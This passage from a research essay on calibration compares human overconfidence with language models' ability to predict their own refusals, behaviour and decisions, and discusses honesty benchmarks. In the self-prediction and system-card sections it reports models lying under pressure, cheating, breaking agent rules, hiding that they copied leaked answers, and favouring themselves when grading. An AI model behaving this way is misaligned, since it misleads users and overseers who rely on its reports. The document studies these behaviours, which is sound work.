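The self-predictions also changed when a model's behaviour changed. After Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer more like a Claude model, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, although the training contained no questions about the model itself. But models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

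### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Binder and colleagues concluded that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. Llama might predict Llama better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is a very different model. A fairer test would compare Llama's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model.

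Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting point before training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answer with the probabilities that it and other models assigned to the two sentences. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. After accounting for how similar the models were, the researchers found no such advantage.

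This shows that the explanation is plausible, but not that it accounts for Binder and colleagues' result. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and without that training, Binder and colleagues' models couldn't do it well either. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that other settings, such as larger commercial models, might give a positive result.

Later experiments have had conflicting results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained their own inner workings better than other models did, even more capable ones. But it also found that models explained similar models better than dissimilar ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other, sometimes stronger, models. By contrast,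 *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's answers, and each predicted the other's answers as well as its own.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behaviour better because they use the same learned concepts to predict it as to produce it, but denies that this shows any awareness of their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Binder and colleagues' models may simply work out the answer internally and read off its second character. That would use information no outsider has, but it wouldn't require the model to represent its own states as such.

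*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether a model can report on itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. The paper applies this test to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models' and no better than chance. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that this kind of privileged access is possible on some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

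A model could be calibrated about its own mistakes without privileged access to its own workings, by knowing how often models like it make them. Weather forecasters can likewise be calibrated without privileged access to the weather. Privileged access matters when someone has to choose between asking a model about itself and asking another model about it.

### Will it refuse?

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) measures calibration about a choice more directly. Four models read 300 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, with two rewordings of each. For each request, they predicted whether they would refuse and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then received the same request in a new conversation. The last column of the table is calculated from Gondil's other figures.

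| | Predictions right | ECE | Right at confidence 5 | Right at lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% | 94% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very well calibrated, but Llama's predictions were right more often when its confidence was lower. Llama tended to predict that it would refuse harmless requests, but then answered them.

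These results are much better than those on programming tasks, partly because the questions were easier, since models nearly always answered some requests and nearly always refused others. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, its predictions were right between 56% and 79% of the time. Accuracy also depends on whether partial refusals count. Gondil counted them, but if only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%. ECE also depends on which probability the researcher assigns to a rating such as 4 out of 5.

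### Self-descriptions that would fit any model

People often want to know how a model will behave across many situations, not how it will answer one prompt. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict this about themselves, using nine existing evaluations of behaviour such as bias, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and giving in to users. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning.

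Each evaluation covers a range of situations, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed a certain behaviour in each situation. In the evaluation of giving in to users, for example, the situations are academic subjects, and the behaviour is abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back. A model might do this on 10% of law questions and 40% of chemistry questions. The researchers then asked each model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour.

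A positive correlation alone wouldn't show self-knowledge, because anyone who knows how AI assistants usually behave could predict fairly well. The researchers therefore made several comparisons using questions that weren't about the model itself.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| *Given a description of the situation* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.04 |
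| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| *Given the model's record in other situations* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | 0.28 |
| *Given the exact test questions* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| *Without asking any model* | |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

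Extra information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself didn't. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did. A model's answers also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that these answers mostly describe AI assistants in general.

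The 0.53 in the last row is an outside view, like predicting a student's finishing date from other students' records. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat it as a standard that self-predictions must beat. They use it to work out how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If the other models' average behaviour has a correlation of $r$ with a model's behaviour, and measurement noise would limit even a perfect predictor to $c$, then the share of the variation that is specific to the model is about

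$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

With $r=0.6$ and $c=0.75$, for example, the share is 36%. It was only about 4% for the evaluation of factual ability, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a model had almost nothing distinctive to know about itself. It was as high as 97% on evaluations of whether agents break the rules they were given. On the two evaluations of this kind, models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22, even when the models were shown the test questions. However, the models saw only the opening of each of these long interactions, which would make prediction hard for anyone.

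Correlations measure discrimination, but the study also has evidence about calibration, because a predicted rate can be read as a probability. A predicted rate of 0% for giving in, for example, amounts to certainty that the model won't give in on any question. Self-predictions from a description were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low on an evaluation of misuse under pressure. Where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They predicted higher rates for themselves where a high rate reflected well on the model, as with factual ability.

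The students in Epley and Dunning's study also overestimated their own charity, and by more than they overestimated their classmates'. But people sometimes know things about their own plans that would make their predictions very useful once the optimism was corrected. Correcting a model's bias in its own favour would help less, because the model has so little information about itself.

Larger models weren't detectably better at predicting themselves. Training four models on records of their own behaviour helped them predict the same kind of behaviour. But it also changed that behaviour, so their new predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

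This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, because the predictions are very different. A model can work out its next word while it reads the question, but its rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations isn't present in any one of them, so it may have nothing to introspect on when predicting that rate.

### Predicting a decision before thinking it through

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, a benchmark that includes a test of whether models can predict the decisions they reach after long reasoning. A model reads an ethical dilemma with two options. The researchers let it reason step by step ten times and record the average probability $p$ that it gives each option. They then ask it to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning, which gives a second set of probabilities, $p'$. Finally, they ask it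 to choose immediately, which gives its gut answer, $p^*$.

The test is whether $p'$ is closer to $p$ than $p^*$ is. If not, the model may only be reporting its gut answer. Naphade and colleagues measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

for a prediction $q$ and options $k$. It is zero when the prediction is perfect. If the model chooses the first option 90% of the time after reasoning, a prediction of 80% scores 0.04 and one of 50% scores 0.37.

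GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned decisions than the answers it gave without reasoning were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that models have access to decisions they haven't yet reached by reasoning.

GPT-5.2's predictions may have scored better than its gut answers only because they were hedged, since this measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model's gut answer is 95% for the first option in two dilemmas, but after reasoning it chooses that option 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. Its average score is 1.20. Predicting 50% for both would improve the score to 0.37, even though doing so requires no knowledge of either decision. Comparing the predictions with gut answers moved towards 50% by whatever fixed amount gives the best score would show whether GPT-5.2 did more than hedge.

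Across the whole benchmark, which also asks models to predict a particular word of their answer, models without special training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But those other models were mostly from different companies, so the objection about similarity still applies. Models that did well on one of the four tasks often didn't do well on the others, which suggests that self-prediction is not a single skill.

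### The link to facts

None of these studies appears to have measured whether models that are better calibrated on factual questions are also better calibrated about themselves. Studies of programming and other agent tasks are best suited to testing this, because researchers already ask the models for a probability of success and could also ask for their confidence on trivia. Barkan and colleagues come closest, but they only observe that discrimination on their programming tasks was similar to what Cash and colleagues found on trivia.

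We would need better measurements to compare a model's calibration on trivia with its calibration when predicting its own choices. Gondil's ratings come close to probabilities, and Blandfort and Pawar's predicted rates can serve as probabilities for groups of events. Binder et al. and Naphade et al. compare a model's predictions with how often it gives each answer, which doesn't test whether its stated confidence is accurate.

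Results from separate studies hint that one company's models may be better calibrated than another's across several tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident by 4.5 points on Nel's forecasts, compared with 15 for GPT-5.2, and by 34 points about programming, compared with 38 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also better calibrated than GPT-5.2 about its refusals. But these results cover only two companies and different versions of their models, and none of the three tests measured calibration on factual questions.

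## Why might calibration fail to carry over?

Some proposed explanations imply that a person who is calibrated on facts will be overconfident about the future, while others imply that people will look better calibrated about the future than about trivia. The results already described can therefore count against some of these explanations.

### Confidence from cues

Most people can't recall whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants, so they look for a clue. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) built a theory of confidence on this in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. In their theory, a person first tries to answer from memory and, if that works, reports 100% confidence. Otherwise, they think of a wider class, such as German cities, and try cues in order of how much they trust them until one separates the two options.

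One such cue is whether a city has a team in the top football league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988–89, when only one of two cities had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this pattern will pick the city with the team and be about 91% sure, getting both the answer and the confidence from the same cue. If no cue applies, the person guesses and says 50%.

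On this theory, people are calibrated as long as they judge correctly how reliable each cue is. Doing this well on one subject doesn't guarantee doing it well on another, because the cues are different. Familiarity is a useful cue to the size of a city, since people hear more about big cities than small ones. It is little use for predicting an election between two candidates everyone has heard of, where the one who comes to mind most easily may be the one who was in the news last week.

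Forecasters also can't remember the answer, and on this theory remembering is the main reason people answer 100%. Fischhoff and MacGregor found that somewhat more people avoided 100% for future events than for facts, which fits the theory. But they also found almost no difference in overconfidence, and we would expect a bigger one if people used such different cues for forecasts and facts.

### Trick questions

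If people have learned their cues well, they should be calibrated on a random sample of questions but overconfident on questions that someone picked because the usual cues mislead. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets it wrong (it's Rome), presumably because New York has colder winters. Quiz-setters prefer such questions to ones where the cue works, such as whether Berlin or Rome is farther north.

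To test this, the researchers drew 25 West German cities at random and asked 80 students which city in each possible pair was larger. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |

The researchers then picked 50 of the city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions. The students were about as overconfident on these as on general knowledge, so the subject of the questions wasn't the cause. Selecting hard questions was enough to make students overconfident even though they were well calibrated on the full set.

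Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin objected in 1992 that the random city pairs were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole result. They had found overconfidence in comparisons of US states, including on two topics where people got only about half the questions right. Juslin and colleagues replied that this finding proves little, because on a scale that starts at 50%, people who get half the answers right can hardly avoid looking overconfident.

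Juslin and colleagues' review of published results suggests that hand-picking questions explains some overconfidence, but not all of it. Mean confidence was 73% in both the 95 hand-picked sets of questions and the 35 randomly sampled ones. People got 64% of the hand-picked questions right, which made them overconfident by 9 points, and 72% of the random ones, which made them overconfident by 1 point. Among hard sets alone, matched at 65% correct, overconfidence was 10 points on the hand-picked sets and 5 on the random ones. About half of it therefore remained without any hand-picking, though this evidence is rather weak because the comparison includes only 12 random sets, from studies that differed in other ways. Harvey (1997) also concluded that representative questions don't remove all overconfidence.

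Researchers can't select trick questions for forecasts in the same way, because they don't know in advance which basketball games fans will get wrong. Trick questions are therefore a good explanation for why Ronis and Yates found more overconfidence on general knowledge than on basketball, even though the basketball questions were harder. But Fischhoff and MacGregor's participants were no less overconfident about events than about equally hard facts. Trick questions should have produced a difference there too, perhaps the 5 points in Juslin and colleagues' matched comparison.

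One possible reason is that researchers select forecasting questions, though not by their outcomes. For example, a government's troubles may lead them to ask whether it will fall by June. Someone who judges only by how rarely governments fall will be too sure that this one will survive, much as the quiz player is too sure about New York.

### When 90% should be 75%

Even if the cues for forecasts are less reliable than the cues for facts, a person's forecasts could go wrong in a very orderly way. It is easiest to see this with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, for example. Suppose that someone's stated odds are exactly right for facts, but the true odds for their forecasts are only the square root of what they state. If they state a probability $p$, the proportion of those forecasts that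 come true is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p}}{\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

When they say 90%, the true odds are 3 to 1, so they should have said 75%. When they say 80%, the true odds are 2 to 1, which is 67%.

| Stated probability | Stated odds | Facts that are true | True odds for forecasts | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 1.22 | 55% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 70% | 1.53 | 60% |
| 80% | 4 | 80% | 2 | 67% |
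| 90% | 9 | 90% | 3 | 75% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% | 9.95 | 91% |

The forecasts are still in the right order, so a reader could use the stated probabilities to pick this person's ten safest predictions. But the forecasts are no longer calibrated. If the person uses 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, their ECE is 0 on facts and 0.11 on forecasts.

Practising on trivia wouldn't help people who are calibrated on trivia but overconfident in their forecasts, because the feedback would show that their 90% answers are already right 90% of the time. Lowering all their forecasts by the same amount would help only roughly. Subtracting 11 percentage points, for example, would turn 90% into 79%, which is still too high, and 60% into 49%, which is too low. The right correction in this case is to take the square root of the odds, which turns 90% into 75% and 60% into about 55%. They could learn that only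 from a record of their forecasts.

### Ignorance and chance

Before US forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011, officials had to judge whether he was there and whether a raid would succeed. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) use this case to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Bin Laden either was or wasn't in the compound, and the officials were uncertain mainly because they lacked information. The raid's success also depended on chance. Psychologists call uncertainty from ignorance epistemic and uncertainty from chance aleatory, and many questions involve both.

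Calibration means the same thing for trivia questions and forecasts, but chance limits how much a forecaster can know. Anyone with enough information could be certain of a trivia answer, but nothing they learn about a fair coin would justify more than 50% confidence that it will land heads. The same evidence should therefore produce less confidence when chance plays a larger part. If one player is 25% stronger than another, a forecaster should be more confident that the stronger player will win at chess than in a hand of poker.

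Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, express this as a formula. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strength of the evidence for each of two possibilities, then the odds that a person gives to A are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{s_A}{s_B}\right)^{k}$$

where a larger $k$ means more extreme probabilities. If the evidence for A is twice as strong, a person with a $k$ of 2 will say 80%, one with a $k$ of 1 will say 67%, and one with a $k$ of 0.5 will say 59%. The forecaster in the square-root example is someone who uses the $k$ that suits facts on forecasts that call for half as much.

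People seem to lower their confidence when they notice the role of chance. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked basketball fans for the probability that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. The average answer was 72% when the question mentioned only that game, and 63% when it also mentioned two other dates on which the teams would play. The extra dates give no information about who will win on 21 March, but they are a reminder that the same two teams can produce different results.

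In another study, 150 college basketball fans estimated probabilities for the same 28 tournament games and rated how knowable or random the results were. They gave more extreme probabilities when they saw a result as more knowable. In the quarter of judgments with the highest knowability ratings, 16% of the probabilities were 0% or 100%, compared with almost none in the lowest quarter.

Trivia answers are highly knowable, so Tannenbaum and colleagues expect people to give more extreme probabilities on trivia than on forecasts, and therefore to be more overconfident. They cite Ronis and Yates, and Wright and Wisudha, in support. But trick questions would also make people more overconfident on trivia, so these results don't distinguish the two explanations. Comparing past and future games, as suggested earlier, would help because neither set contains trick questions.

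Language models also differ in how well they allow for chance. On Michael and colleagues' lifespan questions, guesses by OpenAI's GPT-o3 had a 54% chance of being right, and guesses by Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 3 had a 53% chance. GPT-o3's average confidence was also 54%, but Haiku's was 80% and hardly changed with the difficulty of the question. Haiku therefore guessed nearly as well as GPT-o3 but misjudged or misstated how uncertain its guesses were.

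### What feedback teaches

American weather forecasters have published the chance of rain since the 1960s, and in the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the forecasters' percentages closely matched how often it rained. The forecasters get frequent, prompt feedback, but they learn about pressure charts and clouds from it, so there is no reason to expect it to help them forecast elections.

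Expert bridge players also learn from a long run of similar cases. In 1987, Gideon Keren asked players to estimate the probability that a contract would succeed, meaning that one side would win as many tricks as it had promised. The experts were very well calibrated, but the amateurs were overconfident. Amateurs also see how every hand ends, so good calibration evidently takes a lot of practice or attention as well as feedback.

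According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, Keren observed in a 1991 review that studies had found good calibration only on tasks made up of many nearly interchangeable events. Hands of bridge and days of weather are events of this kind, but wars and elections mostly aren't. If this explanation is right, good calibration shouldn't carry over to subjects where a person hasn't had feedback.

Even within one subject, feedback may improve some judgments and not others. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their own results before each session and saw the results afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to other players and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident.

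Gigerenzer and colleagues offer a reason why people might know their record without using it. After every 50 questions, their students estimated how many they had got right. On general knowledge, these estimates were about one too low on average, while the students' confidence in individual answers implied about seven more right answers than they had given. In a second experiment, 67 of 97 people estimated that some of the answers they had called 100% certain were wrong. Most of the 67 explained that they had been sure of each answer at the time, but knew a few would be wrong and couldn't tell which.

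According to the theory, this happens because people use different cues for the two judgments. They base their estimate of their total score on how they usually do on quizzes, but base their confidence in a single answer on a cue such as whether a city has a football team. Someone could learn from trivia practice that they are usually overconfident and still be 95% sure who will win the next election.

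People can also misjudge how they will do on one kind of test when they rely on their record on another. The students underestimated their scores on the random city pairs by about 9 out of 50, apparently because they expected the usual proportion of trick questions.

### When the world changes

Every forecast relies on the future resembling the past in some way. Gigerenzer and colleagues note that even a person who has learned their cues well will make predictable errors if the environment changes. Suppose the party leading the polls a month before an election has won 90% of the time, but polls have become less accurate and the true figure is now 75%. A forecaster who says 90% has read the record correctly and will still be 15 points overconfident. A trivia test can't detect this problem, because the answers to its questions, such as the circulation of *Playboy* in 1970, are fixed.

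Forecasters can allow for possible changes, but the allowance is usually small. If there is a 10% chance that a lead in the polls has become worthless, the forecaster should say

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

The forecast falls by only 4 points, to 86%. If the change has happened, 86% is still far too high, and every forecast that relies on polls will be wrong in the same direction. A forecaster could therefore look well calibrated for years and then be badly overconfident in a single season.

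If this explanation is right, forecasters should be more overconfident about distant events than near ones. The main studies of people were poorly suited to finding this. Fischhoff and MacGregor used events that would be over within a month, which left little time for anything to change, and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters could update their forecasts as news came in. Language models should be more exposed to the problem when they can't look up recent news. Zhang and Stadie found that models forecast worse on events after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but forecasts can be worse without being overconfident.

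### Predicting oneself

People who predict their own behaviour can consider how strongly they intend to do something, and Koehler and Poon's blood-donation study suggests that they give this cue too much weight. Trivia feedback can't correct this error, because answering trivia questions doesn't involve judging one's intentions.

People may also imagine the future situation wrongly. Someone who pictures filling in a survey probably doesn't picture forgetting about it. This would explain why Koehler and Poon's reminder had so little effect on predictions, and why the students Buehler and colleagues studied hardly thought about past delays. If so, asking people to think about obstacles should lower their predictions, but it didn't in the studies of household projects. Perhaps people thought of the obstacles but assumed they would overcome them.

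Stating a prediction can also change what a person does. In a 1980 experiment, Steven Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and nearly half predicted that they would. When someone later called to ask for their help, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of a group that hadn't been asked to predict. If the 4% is what the first group would have done without predicting, their predictions were more than 40 points above that rate, but only about 17 points above the rate at which they actually agreed.

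Asking people to predict their own behaviour can change it. If they then act as they predicted, they look better calibrated than they would be about predictions they never state. They can also look worse calibrated. A student who is on course to fail an exam, and predicts it, may start working, pass and look underconfident. Asking doesn't always change behaviour, though. Smith, Gerber and Orlich found in 2003 that asking people whether they would vote didn't increase turnout.

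### Causes specific to language models

A language model may have seen a test question, with its answer, many times during training. Suppose that a trivia test has 100 questions and a model has memorised the answers to 60, which it gets right with full confidence. On the other 40, it is 85% confident but right only 60% of the time. Its overconfidence on the whole test is

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 25 = 10 \text{ points}$$

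The model can't have memorised the answers to real forecasts, so if it handles them like the other 40 questions, it will be overconfident by 25 points. If this explanation is right, models will be much more overconfident about new facts than about well-known ones. The best models are underconfident on the kiosk question and similar ones in *ConfidenceBench*, which doesn't fit this prediction, but memorised answers are more likely to cause trouble when the model has a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

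Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, and people may prefer answers that sound sure. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model's calibration worsened with training after the initial stage. On a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. The report doesn't show that a preference for confident answers was the cause.

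If training makes a model sound too sure about everything, a factual test should reveal this, and calibration would carry over in the sense that it is equally poor on trivia, forecasts and self-predictions. Calibration would fail to carry over if the developer then corrected the model's confidence only on questions with known answers.

A model's knowledge also changes from one version to the next, so a method for measuring its confidence may work less well on later versions. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using snapshots that developers saved while training three open models. They trained small add-ons to estimate how likely a snapshot's answer was to be right, then tested them on later snapshots. For comparison, they trained other add-ons on the later snapshots, and also used the model's probability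 of giving an answer as its confidence.

Wang and colleagues focused especially on questions that one snapshot got right and another got wrong. A method that only recognises easy questions would do badly on these, because the question is the same both times and only the model's knowledge has changed. The table shows discrimination for one of the models, Marin 8B, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* A value of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative.

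| Source of confidence | All questions | Questions where the result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of giving the answer | 0.886 | 0.760 |
| Add-on trained on earlier snapshots | 0.834 | 0.759 |
| Add-on trained on the later snapshots | 0.890 | 0.825 |

The first and last methods look equally good across all questions, but the last is clearly better where the model's knowledge changed. In a more extreme test on TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues used an early snapshot's confidence for later snapshots. Discrimination was still about 0.83 to 0.85 across all questions, because mostly the same questions were easy for each snapshot, but it was exactly 0.5 on the questions where the result changed.

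A good score on factual questions can therefore come largely from recognising which facts are widely known, which doesn't help forecast next month's inflation. Wang and colleagues also trained an add-on to work well on one snapshot of a model while giving it random feedback on the next. The add-on generally became useless on the second snapshot without getting worse on the first. Doing well on one test therefore doesn't guarantee doing well on another, even with the same questions and a slightly later snapshot of the same model.

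Ordinary training produced more encouraging results. An add-on trained when a model was 10% of the way through its initial training had a discrimination of 0.870 on the finished model, almost as good as the 0.885 of one trained on the finished model. An add-on trained on the finished model did much worse on the early one, with a discrimination of 0.671. Wang and colleagues suggest that signals present early in training tend to survive, whereas an early model lacks those that develop later.

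### Why some calibration should carry over

The best reason to expect some transfer is the step that facts and forecasts share, turning a feeling of confidence into a number. Winman and colleagues describe one way in which this step could go wrong. People tend to see the difference between 99% and 100% as larger than the difference between 50% and 51%. If someone states a probability $p$, the probability $r$ that the number feels like to them is given by

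$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}$$

A person with a $k$ of 1 uses the scale correctly. A person with a $k$ of 0.5 writes 90% when they feel 75% sure. The arithmetic is the same as in the square-root example, but the error is now in how the person uses numbers, so it should affect trivia and forecasts alike.

Winman and colleagues tested 213 people in Sweden on randomly sampled factual questions. As they expected, people who were worse with numbers were more overconfident. Those who were best with numbers had no overconfidence on average. Skill with numbers is useful on any subject, so this is some reason to expect calibration to carry over. But the study didn't include forecasts, and people who are good with numbers may also differ from others in other ways that matter.

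Studies besides Ronis and Yates's also suggest that people have habits of this kind, but that these account for only part of their calibration. Winman and colleagues describe work by Joshua Klayman and colleagues, who found stable differences in overconfidence between people but large differences between types of question. Jonsson and Allwood found some stability over time but large differences between subject areas.

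Trivia practice should help with whatever part of the error is common to facts and forecasts. Suppose someone writes 90% whenever they feel 75% sure. On facts, they are right 75% of the time when they feel this sure. On forecasts, the true odds are again only the square root of the odds they feel, so 3 to 1 becomes 1.73 to 1, or 63%. Before practice, they are therefore overconfident by 15 points on facts and 27 on forecasts. Trivia feedback teaches them to write 75% instead, which removes their overconfidence about facts but leaves 12 points on forecasts. They would need feedback on forecasts to remove the rest.

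## What can a calibration score on factual questions show about a model's honesty?

A model that writes "I'm 90% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra" makes one claim about Australia and another about itself. The first is true, but the second is misleading if only 60% of the answers the model gives with 90% confidence are right. This is a good reason to treat calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's published tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists it as a component of honesty alongside truthfulness and non-deception. But a model can be honest or dishonest whether its calibration is good or bad.

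### Sincerity and self-knowledge

A stated probability is sincere if it matches how sure the speaker is. A speaker has self-knowledge, as the term is used here, if how sure they are matches how often they are right. A calibration test compares stated probabilities directly with how often the speaker is right, so it doesn't measure sincerity and self-knowledge separately. The table shows invented figures for four people.

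| | How sure they are | What they say | How often they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Julia | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Karim | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Lena | 95% | 80% | 80% |

Julia and Karim are both overconfident by 15 points, so they get the same calibration score. But Julia sincerely reports a mistaken view of herself, while Karim knows how reliable he is and exaggerates. Ivan and Lena both look perfectly calibrated, but Lena doesn't believe the numbers she gives, perhaps because someone told her to subtract 15 points from every estimate.

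The first column is harder to fill in for a language model. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for a match between the uncertainty a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. The paper reviews several studies in which leading models mostly lacked this match. But researchers estimate internal uncertainty in different ways, for example from token probabilities or from how often a model repeats the same answer, and the choice of method can change whether a model counts as faithfully calibrated.

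*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes an experiment in which a forecasting model answered each question ten times at a range of temperatures. As the temperature rose and word choices became more random, the share of answers that agreed with the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but the model's stated confidence stayed near 50%. If agreement measures how sure the model is, it understated its confidence at the lowest temperature and overstated it at the highest. But an ordinary calibration test would have found it overconfident throughout, because its accuracy was about 37% at most of the settings.

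### Testing sincerity with MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, which avoids the problem of measuring confidence. The researchers ask the model what it believes, then put it under pressure to say something else, and compare the two answers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 examples with six kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others test whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already told.

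MASK separates honesty from accuracy. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so under pressure is honest but wrong, while a model that knows the capital is Canberra but says Sydney to please its user is dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. They also criticize many tests of honesty for measuring accuracy instead. The same criticism applies to a Brier score on factual questions, because it depends heavily on accuracy.

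However, MASK doesn't tell us much about stated confidence. A model that is 60% sure of something and claims to be 99% sure has exaggerated its confidence without contradicting its belief. To detect this, a researcher could ask for a probability in a neutral conversation and again in one where, say, the user is a nervous investor who wants certainty. A sincere model should give about the same number both times, whether or not the number is well calibrated.

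### What Anthropic measured in 2026

When AI developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its section on honesty has four tests.

| Test | What the model should do | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions on 41 topics from memory, or decline | Net score of 0.57 |
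| MASK | Stick to its beliefs under pressure | Less honest than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview |
| Self-recognition bias | Grade bad behaviour equally whether or not it is told that Claude was responsible | 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient towards Claude |
| Copying of answers | Tell the user when it takes a solution from a leaked answer | Didn't tell the user 70.1% of the time |

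AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions, and MASK relies largely on them. None of the four tests uses forecasts, self-predictions or stated probabilities. The honesty section of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also lists MASK, along with tests of factual errors in English and other languages. It also includes questions based on false premises and cases where the model invents its input.

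The closest thing to a self-prediction test is an audit elsewhere in the September card that uses AI models to investigate Claude's behaviour. One measure is whether Claude's descriptions of itself match what it does. Another is whether Claude falsely claims to have completed a task, but that concerns work already done. The audit gives scores out of 10, so neither measure shows how often Claude's predictions about itself come true.

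AA-Omniscience doesn't ask for probabilities, but it rewards some knowledge of one's limits. The model gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, as with Barkan and colleagues' contracts. The test therefore checks whether the model knows when its chance is above 50%, but it can't distinguish a model that would claim 99% confidence in an answer from one that would claim 60%.

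The net score also mixes how much a model knows with how often it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Suppose one model gets 78 questions out of 100 right, gets 21 wrong and declines one, while another gets 60 right, gets 3 wrong and declines 37. Both score 0.57, the same as Mythos 5.1, but the first model declines only one of the 22 questions it doesn't get right. *Behold Mythos!* reports a similar pattern for the earlier Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on the overall AA-Omniscience index and on factual recall, but 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly instead of declining.

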